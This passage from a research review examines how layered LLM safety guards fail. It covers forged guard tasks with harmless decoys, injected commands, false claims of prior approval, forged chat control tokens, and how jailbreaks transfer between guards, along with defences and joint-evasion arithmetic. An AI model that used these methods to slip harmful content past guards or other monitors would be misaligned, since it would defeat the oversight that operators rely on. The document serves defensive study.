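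Several guards can miss the same material even when no attack is used. Of the unsafe items in Kang and colleagues' unattacked finance set, ShieldGemma 9B caught 1%, OpenAI's newer moderation model 9% and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety none. All three together could have caught at most about 10%, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% on its own. Most of these misses are probably gaps in the vendors' policies rather than evasions, but a bank that used the first three together would have very little protection against requests for help with financial misconduct.

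*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chat models that answer using retrieved documents, comes closest to measuring overlap directly. It measures agreement between three guards' verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two guards always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%.

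If those rates and the kappa values cover the same answers, WildGuard flagged about 87% of what Llama Guard flagged, and ShieldGemma flagged a little over 60%. ShieldGemma's flags therefore look more independent of Llama Guard's. But adding either guard to Llama Guard would raise the total share flagged to about 22%, and some of the additional flags may be false alarms. The answers came from chat models rather than attackers, so the overlap on jailbreak templates could differ.

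## Can the text under review take over the guard?

The text under review can take over a guard that is a language model. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested guards from five vendors with text that imitated the guard's own task. The most effective imitation for each guard made it label 93% to 100% of flagged harmful items as safe. But the imitation usually had to fit the guard's input format. Plain commands to ignore the policy rarely worked, even though any instruction-following model could read them.

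### One sequence for policy and material

A language-model guard receives its policy and the material it judges as one sequence of tokens. On the film website, for example, the rule against revealing endings and the post itself both arrive as tokens in that sequence. The operator's software inserts the policy and the user's message, with labels to show where each begins. In several guards, those labels are ordinary text that a user could also type. Nothing in the sequence proves who wrote a given word, so the guard must infer this from the labels and its training.

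*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposes a way to measure how well a model separates its instructions from the data it processes. A researcher places a short instruction among the model's instructions in one run and in the data in another, then compares the two responses. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would carry out the short instruction only in the first run. According to the paper, real models should fall between perfect separation and none.

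Encoder classifiers such as Llama Prompt Guard 2 take no written policy as input, so a command to ignore the policy has nothing to override. The command can still raise or lower the classifier's score, because the score depends on the whole text.

### Judging the wrong text

Kanwat left each harmful request readable and unedited, and added a harmless decoy and text that imitated the guard's task. The guard often returned a verdict on the decoy. An application relying on that verdict would have passed on the whole message, including the harmful request.

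The first experiment used 75 harmful requests that Shieldstral had flagged with high confidence. With the forged task added, all 75 passed, and the median score fell from 0.986 to 0.016. None passed when the addition was instead a sentence telling the guard to disregard the request, or harmless filler of similar length.

In a follow-up on 39 requests, Kanwat changed only the decoy. All the requests passed with a harmless decoy and none passed with a harmful one. If the added text had simply caused the guard to answer "safe", the decoy's content should have made little difference. Kanwat concludes that Shieldstral still applies its policy, but to the wrong text. This conclusion is based on the guard's behaviour, because an attempt to trace the mechanism inside the model was inconclusive.

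The benchmark then covered five guards, with up to 600 harmful items for each. The last four columns are caught-only rates.

| Guard | Flagged before the attack | Best of 52 types of forgery | Forgery of the guard's own format | Commands only | Best forgery with a harmful decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 of 600 | 99% | 72% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 of 600 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 11% |
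| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 of 600 | 100% | 74% | 20% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 of 600 | 93% | 82% | 1% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 of 200 | 100% | 72% | 6% | 9% |

The figures for the best forgery are biased towards the attacker, because Kanwat picked the best type for each guard after seeing the results. The next column is fairer, because Kanwat chose that forgery before running the test. That forgery still got at least 72% of flagged items past each guard.

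Judging the wrong text doesn't explain all of these failures. ShieldGemma passed 84% of flagged items even when the decoy was harmful, so the added text seems to have disrupted its classification more generally. Llama Guard 3 passed 41% of flagged items when Kanwat added harmless text with no forgery.

The attack also worked on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, even though its policy sits in the system message, which chat models keep separate from the user's message, and OpenAI trained the model to give the system message priority.

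When OpenAI released that guard, Fortune (2025) reported the view of David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, that publishing a safety classifier helps attackers as well as defenders. The article explained that access to the weights makes prompt injection easier to develop. In Kanwat's main attacks, the attacker saw neither weights nor scores and needed to know only how the guard's input is laid out. Even when the operator kept its policy question secret, an attacker who had to guess it still got every request past Shieldstral.

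Kanwat mostly tested small versions of these guards, and larger ones may behave differently. In a brief check on the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, all 29 flagged requests passed, although the forgery may simply have broken the hosting provider's template. Kanwat also measured only the guards' verdicts, not how often a protected model would have answered the requests. Kanwat reported the attack to all five vendors in October 2026, and none had replied when the paper came out.

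### Do forgeries and commands transfer?

Kanwat counts "cross-model transfer" among the study's confirmed predictions because forgeries beat gpt-oss-safeguard on 30 of 30 requests and Llama Guard 4 on 29 of 29. But Kanwat wrote each forgery to imitate the format of the guard under attack, so these results show only that the method transfers between vendors. Kanwat doesn't report testing the same text on more than one guard, so the study gives no transfer rate.

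Forgeries in generic formats give some indication of what would happen. A single forged task with a harmless decoy got 84–100% of flagged items past Llama Guard 3, whatever style of label it used. It got 71% past Shieldstral when it used a common label style that is also Shieldstral's own. Generic forgeries got 2–13% past gpt-oss-safeguard and at most 18% past Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard usually fails only when the forgery reproduces the guard's whole task.

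Adding Qwen3Guard to Llama Guard 3 would therefore give an operator some protection against generic forgeries. Qwen3Guard missed 64 of the 600 harmful items without any attack, and a generic forgery could get at most about 98 more past it, so no more than 27% could evade both guards. A forgery fitted to Qwen3Guard would evade that guard much more often. It might well get past Llama Guard 3 too, since that guard is easily misled, but nobody appears to have tested this.

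Plain commands seldom worked even on the first guard, though in principle they should transfer more easily because they need no fitting. Commands got at most 7% of flagged items past four of Kanwat's five guards, and 20% past ShieldGemma. When Kanwat asserted that the content was safe, none of the 59 requests flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4 passed.

Larger models resist plain commands as well. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent identical attacks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, three GLM models, and Jev, a judge made by TypeSafe AI. Jev returns a probability for each possible answer to questions the developer has set, rather than generating text. When the request was harmful, commands and excuses changed at most 6% of any judge's blocking decisions. The GPT and GLM judges changed their verdicts about as often when they received the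 same message twice.

In *Same Model, Different Hat*, a post from the security company HiddenLayer, McCauley and Schulz (2025) reported that a single input containing injected text misled both a protected model and the language model judging it.

### Misleading a guard without giving it a command

Some added text makes a false claim about the material, such as that it has a harmless purpose or has already passed a check. It doesn't give an order or forge a task. Li, Huang and colleagues tested such claims on 100 phishing emails and reported caught-only rates.

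One sentence claiming a harmless purpose made Llama Guard 3 8B miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged. It had flagged only 52, so it missed about 32. The same sentence changed between 0% and 28% of the GPT and GLM judges' decisions and none of Jev's, so Llama Guard, which was built for safety classification, was the easiest of the seven systems to mislead this way.

False evidence of an earlier approval transferred more evenly. Its strongest form got 29% of flagged emails past Jev, 33% past GPT-6 Astra and 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8–11% past the GLM judges. Because models from three vendors received the same text, these rates are better evidence about transfer than Kanwat's separate forgeries, though they don't measure how often the same email got past several models.

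The success of these forgeries depends heavily on the guard's task. None of the eight forgeries aimed at Jev's input format got any harmful requests through. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that Jev does best when it has one clear cue to check, whereas detecting phishing requires weighing the sender, links, tone and urgency together. They tested only one task of that kind, so the explanation is tentative. Kanwat found that false approvals were also weak against Shieldstral, clearing 6–19% of flagged items in an exploratory test, compared with 96% for a forged task.

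A changed verdict isn't always a mistake. Another added sentence asked only for a general explanation of why someone might do the harmful thing. It changed 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocking decisions and 9% of Jev's. A general explanation may do little harm, so GPT-6 Astra could have been right to let those messages through. Whether it was right depends on what the protected model would have written, which the study didn't measure.

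Llama Prompt Guard 2, the encoder, flagged 100% of hidden instructions when the text claimed a harmless purpose, up from 66% without the claim. The claim had the opposite effect on Llama Guard 3. Llama Prompt Guard 2 was trained to detect attempts at manipulation, and a sentence vouching for the text probably resembles one. If such a sentence also makes it flag more harmless documents, an attacker could use it to cause false alarms.

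An encoder has no policy for the text under review to override, but it can still fail badly as a guard. At the usual threshold, Prompt Guard 2 would have flagged none of the hidden instructions in this test. Li, Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold until the larger version caught 64%, with false alarms on 5% of clean cases. In Hackett and colleagues' tests, the earlier Prompt Guard also missed most prompts with altered characters.

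### Guards that answer instead of classifying

A guard can also treat the text under review as a request to answer, even when nobody has tried to take it over. In Young's evaluation of ten guards, two sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of judging them. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the kind of content the guard should have blocked, including disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people.

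Young suggests that the guards reverted to behaving like the general-purpose assistants they were built from. That fits the structural problem, since a guard that reads a request in the same sequence as its own instructions may carry out the request. But the result may depend partly on how Young set up the test. When Young tried instruction formats designed for other guards, 13–21% of Nemotron's outputs could not be read as a verdict.

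The figures are also less precise than they look. Young found the answers by searching automatically for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand. Each reply was limited to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so even the articles Young calls complete must have been short.

Young argues that this failure turns a defence into a source of harmful content. In most systems the user never sees the guard's output, so the greater danger is that a harmful request gets through. This can happen when the application finds no "unsafe" label in the output, unless the operator has set it to block unreadable verdicts.

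Extra verdicts can also let attacks through. When a message contained several forged tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes returned a verdict on each. Two types of attack succeeded about 3% of the time if any "unsafe" verdict counted as a flag, but about 90% of the time if the application read only the last verdict.

Another remedy is to read the verdict from a classifier head, an extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each label. A guard that returns only these scores can't write an answer to the user's request. Shieldstral also prevents such answers, but without an extra layer, by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

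Neither reading label probabilities nor adding a classifier head stops forged tasks. Kanwat read label probabilities from four of the five guards, and the forgeries still changed them. In Shieldstral, the verdict was already present at the last position in the text several layers before the output. A classifier head attached there would probably return the same wrong answer unless the vendor also trained the model to resist the attack.

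Jev also avoids written answers, but its phishing results show that this isn't enough. Its strictness on harmful requests comes with more false alarms. It flagged 27% of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, while the GPT and GLM judges flagged 9–17%.

### Control tokens that users cannot forge

Chat models use control tokens to mark where each turn begins and who is speaking. A tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, often turns the typed name of a control token into the real one. Anyone who can give the model text can then fake a new turn.

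Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, examined 256 tokenizers for chat models and found that all of them let an attacker forge control tokens. The setting usually recommended as a fix left 57% of them vulnerable, because it protects only tokens that the developer has marked as special. It left 85% of the Qwen tokenizers and 82% of NVIDIA's vulnerable, but none of Meta's, Google's or OpenAI's. A guard usually inherits its tokenizer from the model it is built on, so the same setting may protect one guard in a stack but not another.

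In their solution, the operator's software inserts the control tokens, and a user who types the name of one produces only ordinary text. No control token got through in 16,415 tests with variations on these names, compared with 27% of the time by default. The method doesn't alter the user's message, and the models' accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9% with it and 89.1% without it.

This defence closes one route completely, but text that merely looks like a new turn can still mislead a model. Across five chat models, a forged user turn worked 99.9% of the time with real control tokens and 92.8% of the time without them. On some models, the defence helped more when the operator also told the model to treat the user's text as data. The attack's success rate then fell from 98% to 50% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 99% to 23% on Ministral 3 8B. Under the original instructions, the success rate of one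 forgery that imitated the operator's own message rose from 47% to 68%.

Yang and colleagues didn't test guards, and their method wouldn't stop forgeries that imitate plain-text labels, like those used against Shieldstral. To protect such a guard, a vendor would have to mark the material with reserved tokens and train the guard to interpret them. When Kanwat put reserved tokens around the material without training Shieldstral on them, forged tasks got past it 77% of the time, compared with 75% before.

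### Training against forged tasks

Simpler fixes did little in Kanwat's tests on Shieldstral. Adding a warning to the policy didn't reduce the attack's success rate, and three ways of neutralising or fencing off labels in the text under review left it at 88–93%. A filter that flagged any text containing a label from a fixed list stopped forgeries that used those labels, but missed 23% of the forgeries in a more varied set. It also flagged 55% of harmless texts such as forms, FAQs and chat logs, which naturally contain labels.

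Kanwat had more success with training. Each training example had known parts, such as a request and a decoy, and Kanwat used the original guard to score them separately. The new guard then learned to aim for

target = max(score of the whole text, score of part 1, score of part 2, …)

If a request scores 0.95 alone, the decoy scores 0.01 and the two together score 0.02, the target score for the combination is 0.95. This trains the guard not to lower a harmful request's score when someone adds harmless text.

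After about 17 minutes of training on one consumer graphics card, forged tasks got past the guard 0.8–1.6% of the time, down from 75%. The test used decoys and types of forgery absent from training. On unaltered text, the guard caught about as many harmful items as before and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

Taking the maximum was important. Kanwat trained another version to copy only the original item's score, and it resisted forgeries almost as well, but it learned to disregard the decoy. When the original item was harmless and the decoy was harmful, this version flagged fewer than 1% of messages, while the version trained on the maximum flagged more than 95%.

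In a less demanding test, the same training reduced the success rate of forgeries on Llama Guard 3 from 82% to 2.5%, which suggests other vendors could use the method. But the training also raised the share of harmless messages flagged from 2% to 23% when they contained a forged task with a harmless decoy. Someone might paste such text innocently, for example when asking about moderation software.

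The trained guard still failed against an attacker who could see its scores. A search allowed 300 attempts per item got 47 of 50 harmful items past the guard, mostly by arranging the added text in ways that training had rarely covered. For 26 of those items, ordinary harmless text chosen by the same kind of search was enough. Adding reserved tokens to the trained guard cut the search's successes from 47 to 34. This was the only test in which the tokens clearly helped.

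Hiding the scores may not hinder attackers much. Li, Huang and colleagues ran a shorter search on 50 blocked requests, with at most eight attempts each. It succeeded against Jev on 5 requests when the attacker saw probabilities and on 4 when the attacker saw only the decision. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded 11 times with probabilities and 14 times without.

### Separate channels for policy and material

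Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no defence inside an ordinary language model can guarantee protection. They ask for a model whose decisions depend on what untrusted text means and never on how somebody has encoded it. If *s* is the operator's instruction, and *u* and *u′* are two versions of a text with the same meaning, the requirement is

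decision(s, u) = decision(s, u′)

The argument begins with the difficulty of telling trusted and untrusted text apart once the model has converted both into the same kind of internal representation. If half the examples come from each source, even the best possible detector makes errors at a rate of

(1 − TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap at all. At a distance of 0.98, the detector would be wrong 1% of the time. The untrusted text also has to influence the decision, or the model couldn't respond to it. Since one meaning has endlessly many possible encodings and training covers only some of them, good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

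This argument supports the conclusion that training alone can't certify a guard. It doesn't prove that every guard has an input that breaks it, although the last step of the proof infers this from the first claim. For example, a guard that flagged everything would be useless but would meet the requirement perfectly. The argument also doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and both chat models in the paper's small test refused all the harmful requests.

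The requirement also covers more than injected instructions. An encoder has no policy in its input, but it still violates the requirement whenever swapping letters for lookalikes changes its verdict. Guards without instructions are therefore no closer to guaranteeing that they meet it.

Pant and colleagues exempt systems that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by design, for example by processing them in separate models with a restricted connection. A guard can use this idea only in part, because its verdict has to depend on the text it reviews. Separate channels could stop a post from rewriting the policy, but the post could still contain false claims about itself.

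*ASIDE* (2025) offers a practical version. The model applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that comes from data, so the same word has a different representation in an instruction and in a document. Nothing the user types can undo the rotation. The method requires software that can separate instructions from data. A guard's software can do this because the operator writes the policy and the user supplies the material.

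Yang and colleagues tested a model trained with *ASIDE* against four kinds of injection, including forged turns. None succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, whereas against a comparable model without ASIDE, they succeeded between 7% and 98% of the time, depending on the attack. But accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 86% to 75%. These were general chat models doing tasks such as sentiment classification, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy a guard would lose.

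## Why do some attacks transfer and others fail?

An attack transfers when it relies on something the source and target models share. This is nearly circular, so an explanation is useful only if it specifies in advance what the models must share. Four explanations do this, and each implies a prediction about guard models.

| Explanation | Prediction for guards from two vendors |
|---|---|
| Models share their input text but not their internal representations | Altered text can transfer; changes that work on one model's internal numbers can't |
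| Meaning carries over between models | Reworded requests transfer better than meaningless strings |
| Related models make related errors | Guards with the same parent model or training data fail on the same attacks |
| The search over-fits its source | Attacks transfer better when the search depends less on one guard's quirks |

Most of the evidence for these four explanations comes from chat models or vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. None of them fits every guard result, though the first fits the image results well. The third matters most to an operator choosing a second vendor, but the guard results give it little support.

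### Shared text and private representations

Gupta and colleagues investigated why image jailbreaks had failed to transfer when text jailbreaks had succeeded. They distinguish attacks on the input from attacks on a model's representations, the lists of numbers the model computes from the input.

Suppose two film websites have guards that give every post the same spoiler score, so rewording a post changes both scores equally. When a post mentions a death, the third internal number rises in the first guard and the seventh rises in the second. Someone who could directly lower the first guard's third number would get spoilers past it, but lowering the second guard's third number would change something unrelated.

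The mathematical version starts with a network that computes a score

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the input x into a list of H numbers and w weights and adds them. A second network rotates those numbers by a matrix Q and rotates its weights to match, so it gives the same score for every input. Any altered input does identical damage to both networks. But if the attacker adds δ to the representation, the first score changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. When Q is a random rotation, the second change is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way. For the strongest attack of a given size, the average size of the second change relative to the first is roughly

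√(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 numbers in the representation, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues' experiments are mostly consistent with this. When they searched for changes to the inner layers of image classifiers, the changes worked far less well on networks left out of the search, although changes to the first layer occasionally transferred. For chat models, they tuned 80 artificial embeddings to put before a prompt, then tried them on other models whose embeddings had the same length. The tuned embeddings seldom made those models' answers more harmful.

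The embeddings did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues made 13 versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving copies during training. Embeddings tuned on one version often worked as well on the others. The average cosine similarity between these versions' representations was above 0.9 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction), compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

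In a vision-language model, a vision encoder processes the image, and a projector converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues argue that projectors differ so much between models that changing the pixels acts like changing a representation only one model uses. When they skipped the projector and tuned the representation that follows it, the attack transferred. This points to the projector as the obstacle, but attackers can't bypass it because they can submit only pixels.

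The explanation fits the four image guards that Shi and colleagues tested, where transfer stayed below 4%. But low transfer isn't guaranteed for images, because perturbations tuned on several open encoders at once have misled commercial models.

For text, the explanation implies that transfer is possible but doesn't predict how much to expect. The proof of perfect transfer assumes that two networks give the same score to every input, and guards from different vendors don't. Every text attack on a guard changes the input, whether it adds a suffix or presents the request as a bedtime story, so the distinction between attacks that change the input and other attacks can't explain why Leong's suffixes evaded one guard more often than another.

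### Meaning and gibberish

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) took prompts that had jailbroken one chat model and counted how many also worked on another. Jailbreaks that a separate language model had written in ordinary language transferred more readily than GCG suffixes, which are strings of odd tokens. A suffix may work because of an accident in how one model learned those tokens, whereas a jailbreak written as a bedtime story works because of its meaning, which any capable chat model can understand.

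Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar contrast in *Guiding not Forcing*. Some hand-written jailbreaks transferred well, while GCG attacks did poorly even on chat models with much weaker defences than the source model. In one example, GPT-4 replied to a GCG attack that the text was jumbled and the request unclear.

An adversarial string can transfer even if it is unreadable. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which properties of suffixes predict transfer between chat models. The strongest predictor was how far a suffix moved the model's internal state away from its refusal direction, a pattern associated with declining a request. Gibberish can have this effect on several models if it changes their internal states in similar ways.

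Among guards, the best support for this explanation comes from false evidence of earlier approval. It worked about equally well on Jev and two OpenAI models, but less well on the GLM judges. The disguised business enquiries that misled nearly every guard in Young's evaluation also fit the explanation, although nobody had tuned them on a source guard.

Other results don't fit the idea that attacks transfer because they are readable or persuasive. The emoji technique that defeated the detectors in Hackett and colleagues' study adds no persuasive meaning, and PRP's strings were gibberish. Plain commands to ignore the policy are readable but seldom worked.

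Attacks may transfer between guards when they exploit a gap that many vendors have left, and fail when they depend on one guard's quirks. Emoji encoding probably works because few vendors trained their guards on such text. Polite business language works if guards have learned to look for openly harmful wording. Only the business language attack relies on meaning, but both gaps are widespread, so reliance on meaning may be a less useful guide to transfer.

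### Common ancestry and training data

The evidence from one family of chat models that related models share weaknesses is weaker than it first appeared. Such a pattern would be useful in practice because an operator can look up which model a guard is built on.

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma. It used an automated search to build a varied set of jailbreaks for each generation, then tried each set on the other generations. Attacks from other generations reportedly succeeded 44 to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 14 to 18% on Gemma 4. These rates count every answer that wasn't a refusal, including harmless ones. The revised version, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), counts only answers that a judge model labelled harmful, and its rates are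 much lower.

| Target | Attacks evolved on the target, harmful answers | Attacks from other generations, not refused | Attacks from other generations, harmful answers | Plain requests, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 49–52% | 4.7–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 44–46% | 4.5–6.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 14–18% | 1.4–2.8% | 4.6% |

The last column shows the results for 400 harmful requests sent without a jailbreak. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, attacks taken from another generation succeeded less often than these plain requests. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts may contain different mixtures of harm, and Mitra ran the plain requests only once per model. Still, there is no sign that the attacks transferred much.

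The transfer columns also include attacks that had failed on their source. Attacks evolved on Gemma 3 drew harmful answers 33.7% of the time from that model and 2.4% of the time from Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 3 can have transferred. The judge's labels are also uncertain. When Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers that the judge had labeled harmful, the larger model also labeled 34 of them harmful.

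These results also fit poorly with the second explanation. The search used role-play, hypothetical framing and claims of authority, which all depend on meaning, though it combined many of them with encodings.

However, models that share only a vendor and a name are loosely related. The four Gemma models range from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and only the last two read images. More closely related models behave differently, as Gupta and colleagues' 13 versions of one Llama model did. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b-chat and found that a predictor using the parent's internal representations was about 75% accurate in predicting whether a jailbreak would transfer to a version not used to build the predictor.

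Attacks may transfer more predictably between models that represent text similarly, whatever the models' origins. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured similarity by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts inside each model, then calculating how much those neighbours overlapped between models. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. This relationship was never weak for highly similar pairs, though it was also strong for some dissimilar pairs.

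They then raised the similarity by training one chat model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the imitating model's own refusals so that it kept its safety training. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the training used none of that model's answers to harmful requests. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. It also qualifies the first explanation, since these were text attacks and their transfer still depended on the models' representations.

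Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers, which include guards, because attackers can exploit this similarity against safety training inside a chat model. But guards are trained models too, and they didn't test whether someone could build a surrogate by imitating a guard's scores.

Vendors may also make their guards similar without intending to. Researchers trained the image guard ShieldVLM partly on explanations that GPT-4o wrote and people reviewed, according to *ShieldVLM* (2025). OpenAI's moderation model is descended from GPT-4o, so the two guards could have more in common than one would expect from different developers. But ShieldVLM had only 4,238 training examples, so the effect might be small, and no one appears to have published a test for it.

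ShieldVLM also creates a problem for the ancestry explanation. It started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and Qwen-Guard, another of the four guards in Shi and colleagues' matrix, comes from the same Qwen2.5-VL family. A third, LLaVA-Guard, uses a version of the older Qwen2, according to its model card. AIML-TUDA made both LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, and its cards for LLaVA-Guard and the three-billion-parameter Qwen-Guard list the same training set. Yet perturbations hardly transferred between any pair.

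That result also weakens Shi and colleagues' explanation that the guards use different vision encoders. The two guards' encoders could still differ, though, because Qwen2.5-VL comes in several sizes and further training may have changed the encoders. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' work on image defences and vision encoders offers a way to reconcile the findings. Sharing the rest of the system didn't guarantee transfer, which increased only when the parts that differed were sensitive to the same changes.

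Tests on text guards give no clearer support. In Leong's test, the classifier more closely related to the source was harder to evade, and ProtectAI's two detectors performed very differently on the same altered injections. Furniturewala and Zubiaga claim that transfer depends on the dataset, but their evidence comes from a single target guard.

The closest evidence that attacks transfer more easily within a model family comes from models that grade mathematics answers. Omni-Judge was much easier to fool with strings found on its own family than with strings found on another, but Qwen3-30B was about equally easy to fool with both. Operators have some reason to avoid using two guards fine-tuned from the same parent model, but the guard results don't show that choosing unrelated parents is enough to prevent transfer.

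### Over-fitting to the source

A search that tries thousands of changes against one model will find many that exploit details of that model alone. This is over-fitting. If over-fitting is the main obstacle to transfer, attacks should transfer better when the search is rewarded less for exploiting those details.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that GCG imposes constraints on the source model's answer that a harmful answer doesn't have to meet. They removed two of these constraints and optimized attacks on Llama 3 8B. The average success rate on seven other chat models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, but the attacks also succeeded much more often on Llama 3 8B itself.

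| Source model | Search | Success on the source | Average success on other models | Other models ÷ source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | standard | 31.5% | 18.4% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | revised | 85.2% | 50.3% | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | standard | 50.8% | 20.5% | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | revised | 77.8% | 49.9% | 0.64 |

On Llama 3, the ratio in the last column barely changes, so the revised attacks may succeed more often against other models only because their success rate rose on all models, including the source. The Llama 2 result is better evidence of over-fitting, since success on the other models rose faster than success on the source. Neither ratio is a true transfer rate, because the attacks that succeed against the other models may not be the ones that succeed against the source. Results from the standard search on Llama 3 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points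 across three runs.

With Llama 3 as the source, making only one of the two changes raised the average on other models to 44.8%, while making only the other lowered it to 14.1%. The revision also affected the readable part of the prompts, so the second explanation could account for some of the gain.

Even with less over-fitting, the attacks' success still depended heavily on the target's own defences. The revised attacks tuned on Llama 3 worked 88% of the time on Vicuna and on Qwen2, but only 21% on Llama 2, 14% on GPT-4 and 11% on Gemma.

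*Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image classifier designs to resist adversarial examples and found that attacks made on them transferred better than attacks made on ordinary classifiers. One possible reason is that the training removes superficial weaknesses, so the attack search has to find more general ones. The result may not carry over from images to text, but if guards behave the same way, a hardened open guard would stop more direct attacks while also giving attackers a better surrogate. This is worth checking before publishing a hardened guard.

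If over-fitting explains why some attacks fail to transfer, tuning an attack on several models at once should also help. Gupta and colleagues varied the number of source classifiers from one to seven and found no such effect. Attacks on the pixels had little room to improve, since they already transferred almost as well as they worked on the source. But extra sources also didn't help attacks on inner layers, which had plenty of room to improve.

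Results on guard models are consistent with over-fitting but don't isolate it as the cause of failed transfer. Images tuned on a single guard hardly transferred, while the more successful image perturbations and PRP's strings came from searches over several surrogates. But these studies differ in much more than the number of source models. The closest thing to a controlled test would be to repeat Leong's experiment with suffixes tuned on one, two and four classifiers, and try each set on the same unseen guard.

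### What changes when the target is a guard

Gupta and colleagues' simple network is in some ways closer to a guard than to a chat model, because a guard returns only a label or a score. If two vendors trained their guards on similar examples under similar policies, the guards might score text similarly even if their internal representations were very different. Text attacks could then transfer well between guards that were not derived from the same model.

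The gain that Yang, Zhang and colleagues achieved is less likely to carry over to guard models. Their revision loosened the requirements on a long answer, and there is little to loosen when a guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe". A search can still overfit to a guard by exploiting the few tokens that happen to change its score.

Guards also differ from chat models because they classify text instead of answering or refusing requests. Suffixes that transfer between chat models seem to work largely by moving those models away from refusal. Fine-tuning may give a guard an equivalent internal direction that separates safe text from unsafe text. It is unknown whether Llama Guard and ShieldGemma would have similar directions, and the answer could differ between harm categories.

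Many guards take the policy as input along with the text, so an attack tuned under one policy might fail on the same guard under another.

A fairly small experiment could separate the effect of the base model from that of the training data. A researcher could fine-tune two unrelated base models on each of two sets of labelled text, under one written policy, to produce four guards. Some pairs would share only a base model, some only a training set, and some neither. If attacks transferred mainly between guards with the same base model, operators should choose guards by their base model. If they transferred mainly between guards with the same training set, operators would need vendors to disclose where their labels came from.

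## How much does a second vendor's guard add against an attacker?

A second vendor's guard can stop from less than a third to nearly all of the attacks that get past the first guard, depending on how well attacks transfer between the two. It helps least when the attacker can test inputs on both guards. It also refuses some harmless messages that the first guard would have let through.

### Multiplying evasion by transfer

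An attack prepared against the first guard gets through the stack only if it evades that guard and then the second one too. Under the either-flags rule,

joint evasion rate = evasion rate on the first guard × transfer rate to the second

Suppose 80% of attempts evade the first guard. If 3% of those transfer to the second guard, it stops the other 97%, and 2.4% of all attempts get past both. If 70% transfer, the second guard stops 30%, and 56% of all attempts get past both.

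The transfer rate in this formula has to be the all-attacks rate, not the caught-only rate. The poor classifier in the earlier worked example had a caught-only rate of 10% and an all-attacks rate of 64%. An operator who added it as a second guard and used the caught-only rate in the formula would expect 8% of attempts to get through, when 51% actually would.

The formula covers one check of one text. In the bank's system, both guards also check the reply, and the protected model may refuse the request, so fewer attempts would end in a harmful answer.

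### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a chance j of evading both guards, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − j)ⁿ

An attacker with a 2.4% chance of success per attempt has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The table keeps the first guard's evasion rate at 80% and varies the transfer rate. Leong measured the 6% and 24% transfer rates from a small classifier to Text-Moderation and Llama Guard 3.

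| Transfer rate | Joint evasion rate | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.4% | 22% | 91% |
| 6% | 4.8% | 39% | 99% |
| 24% | 19.2% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 56% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

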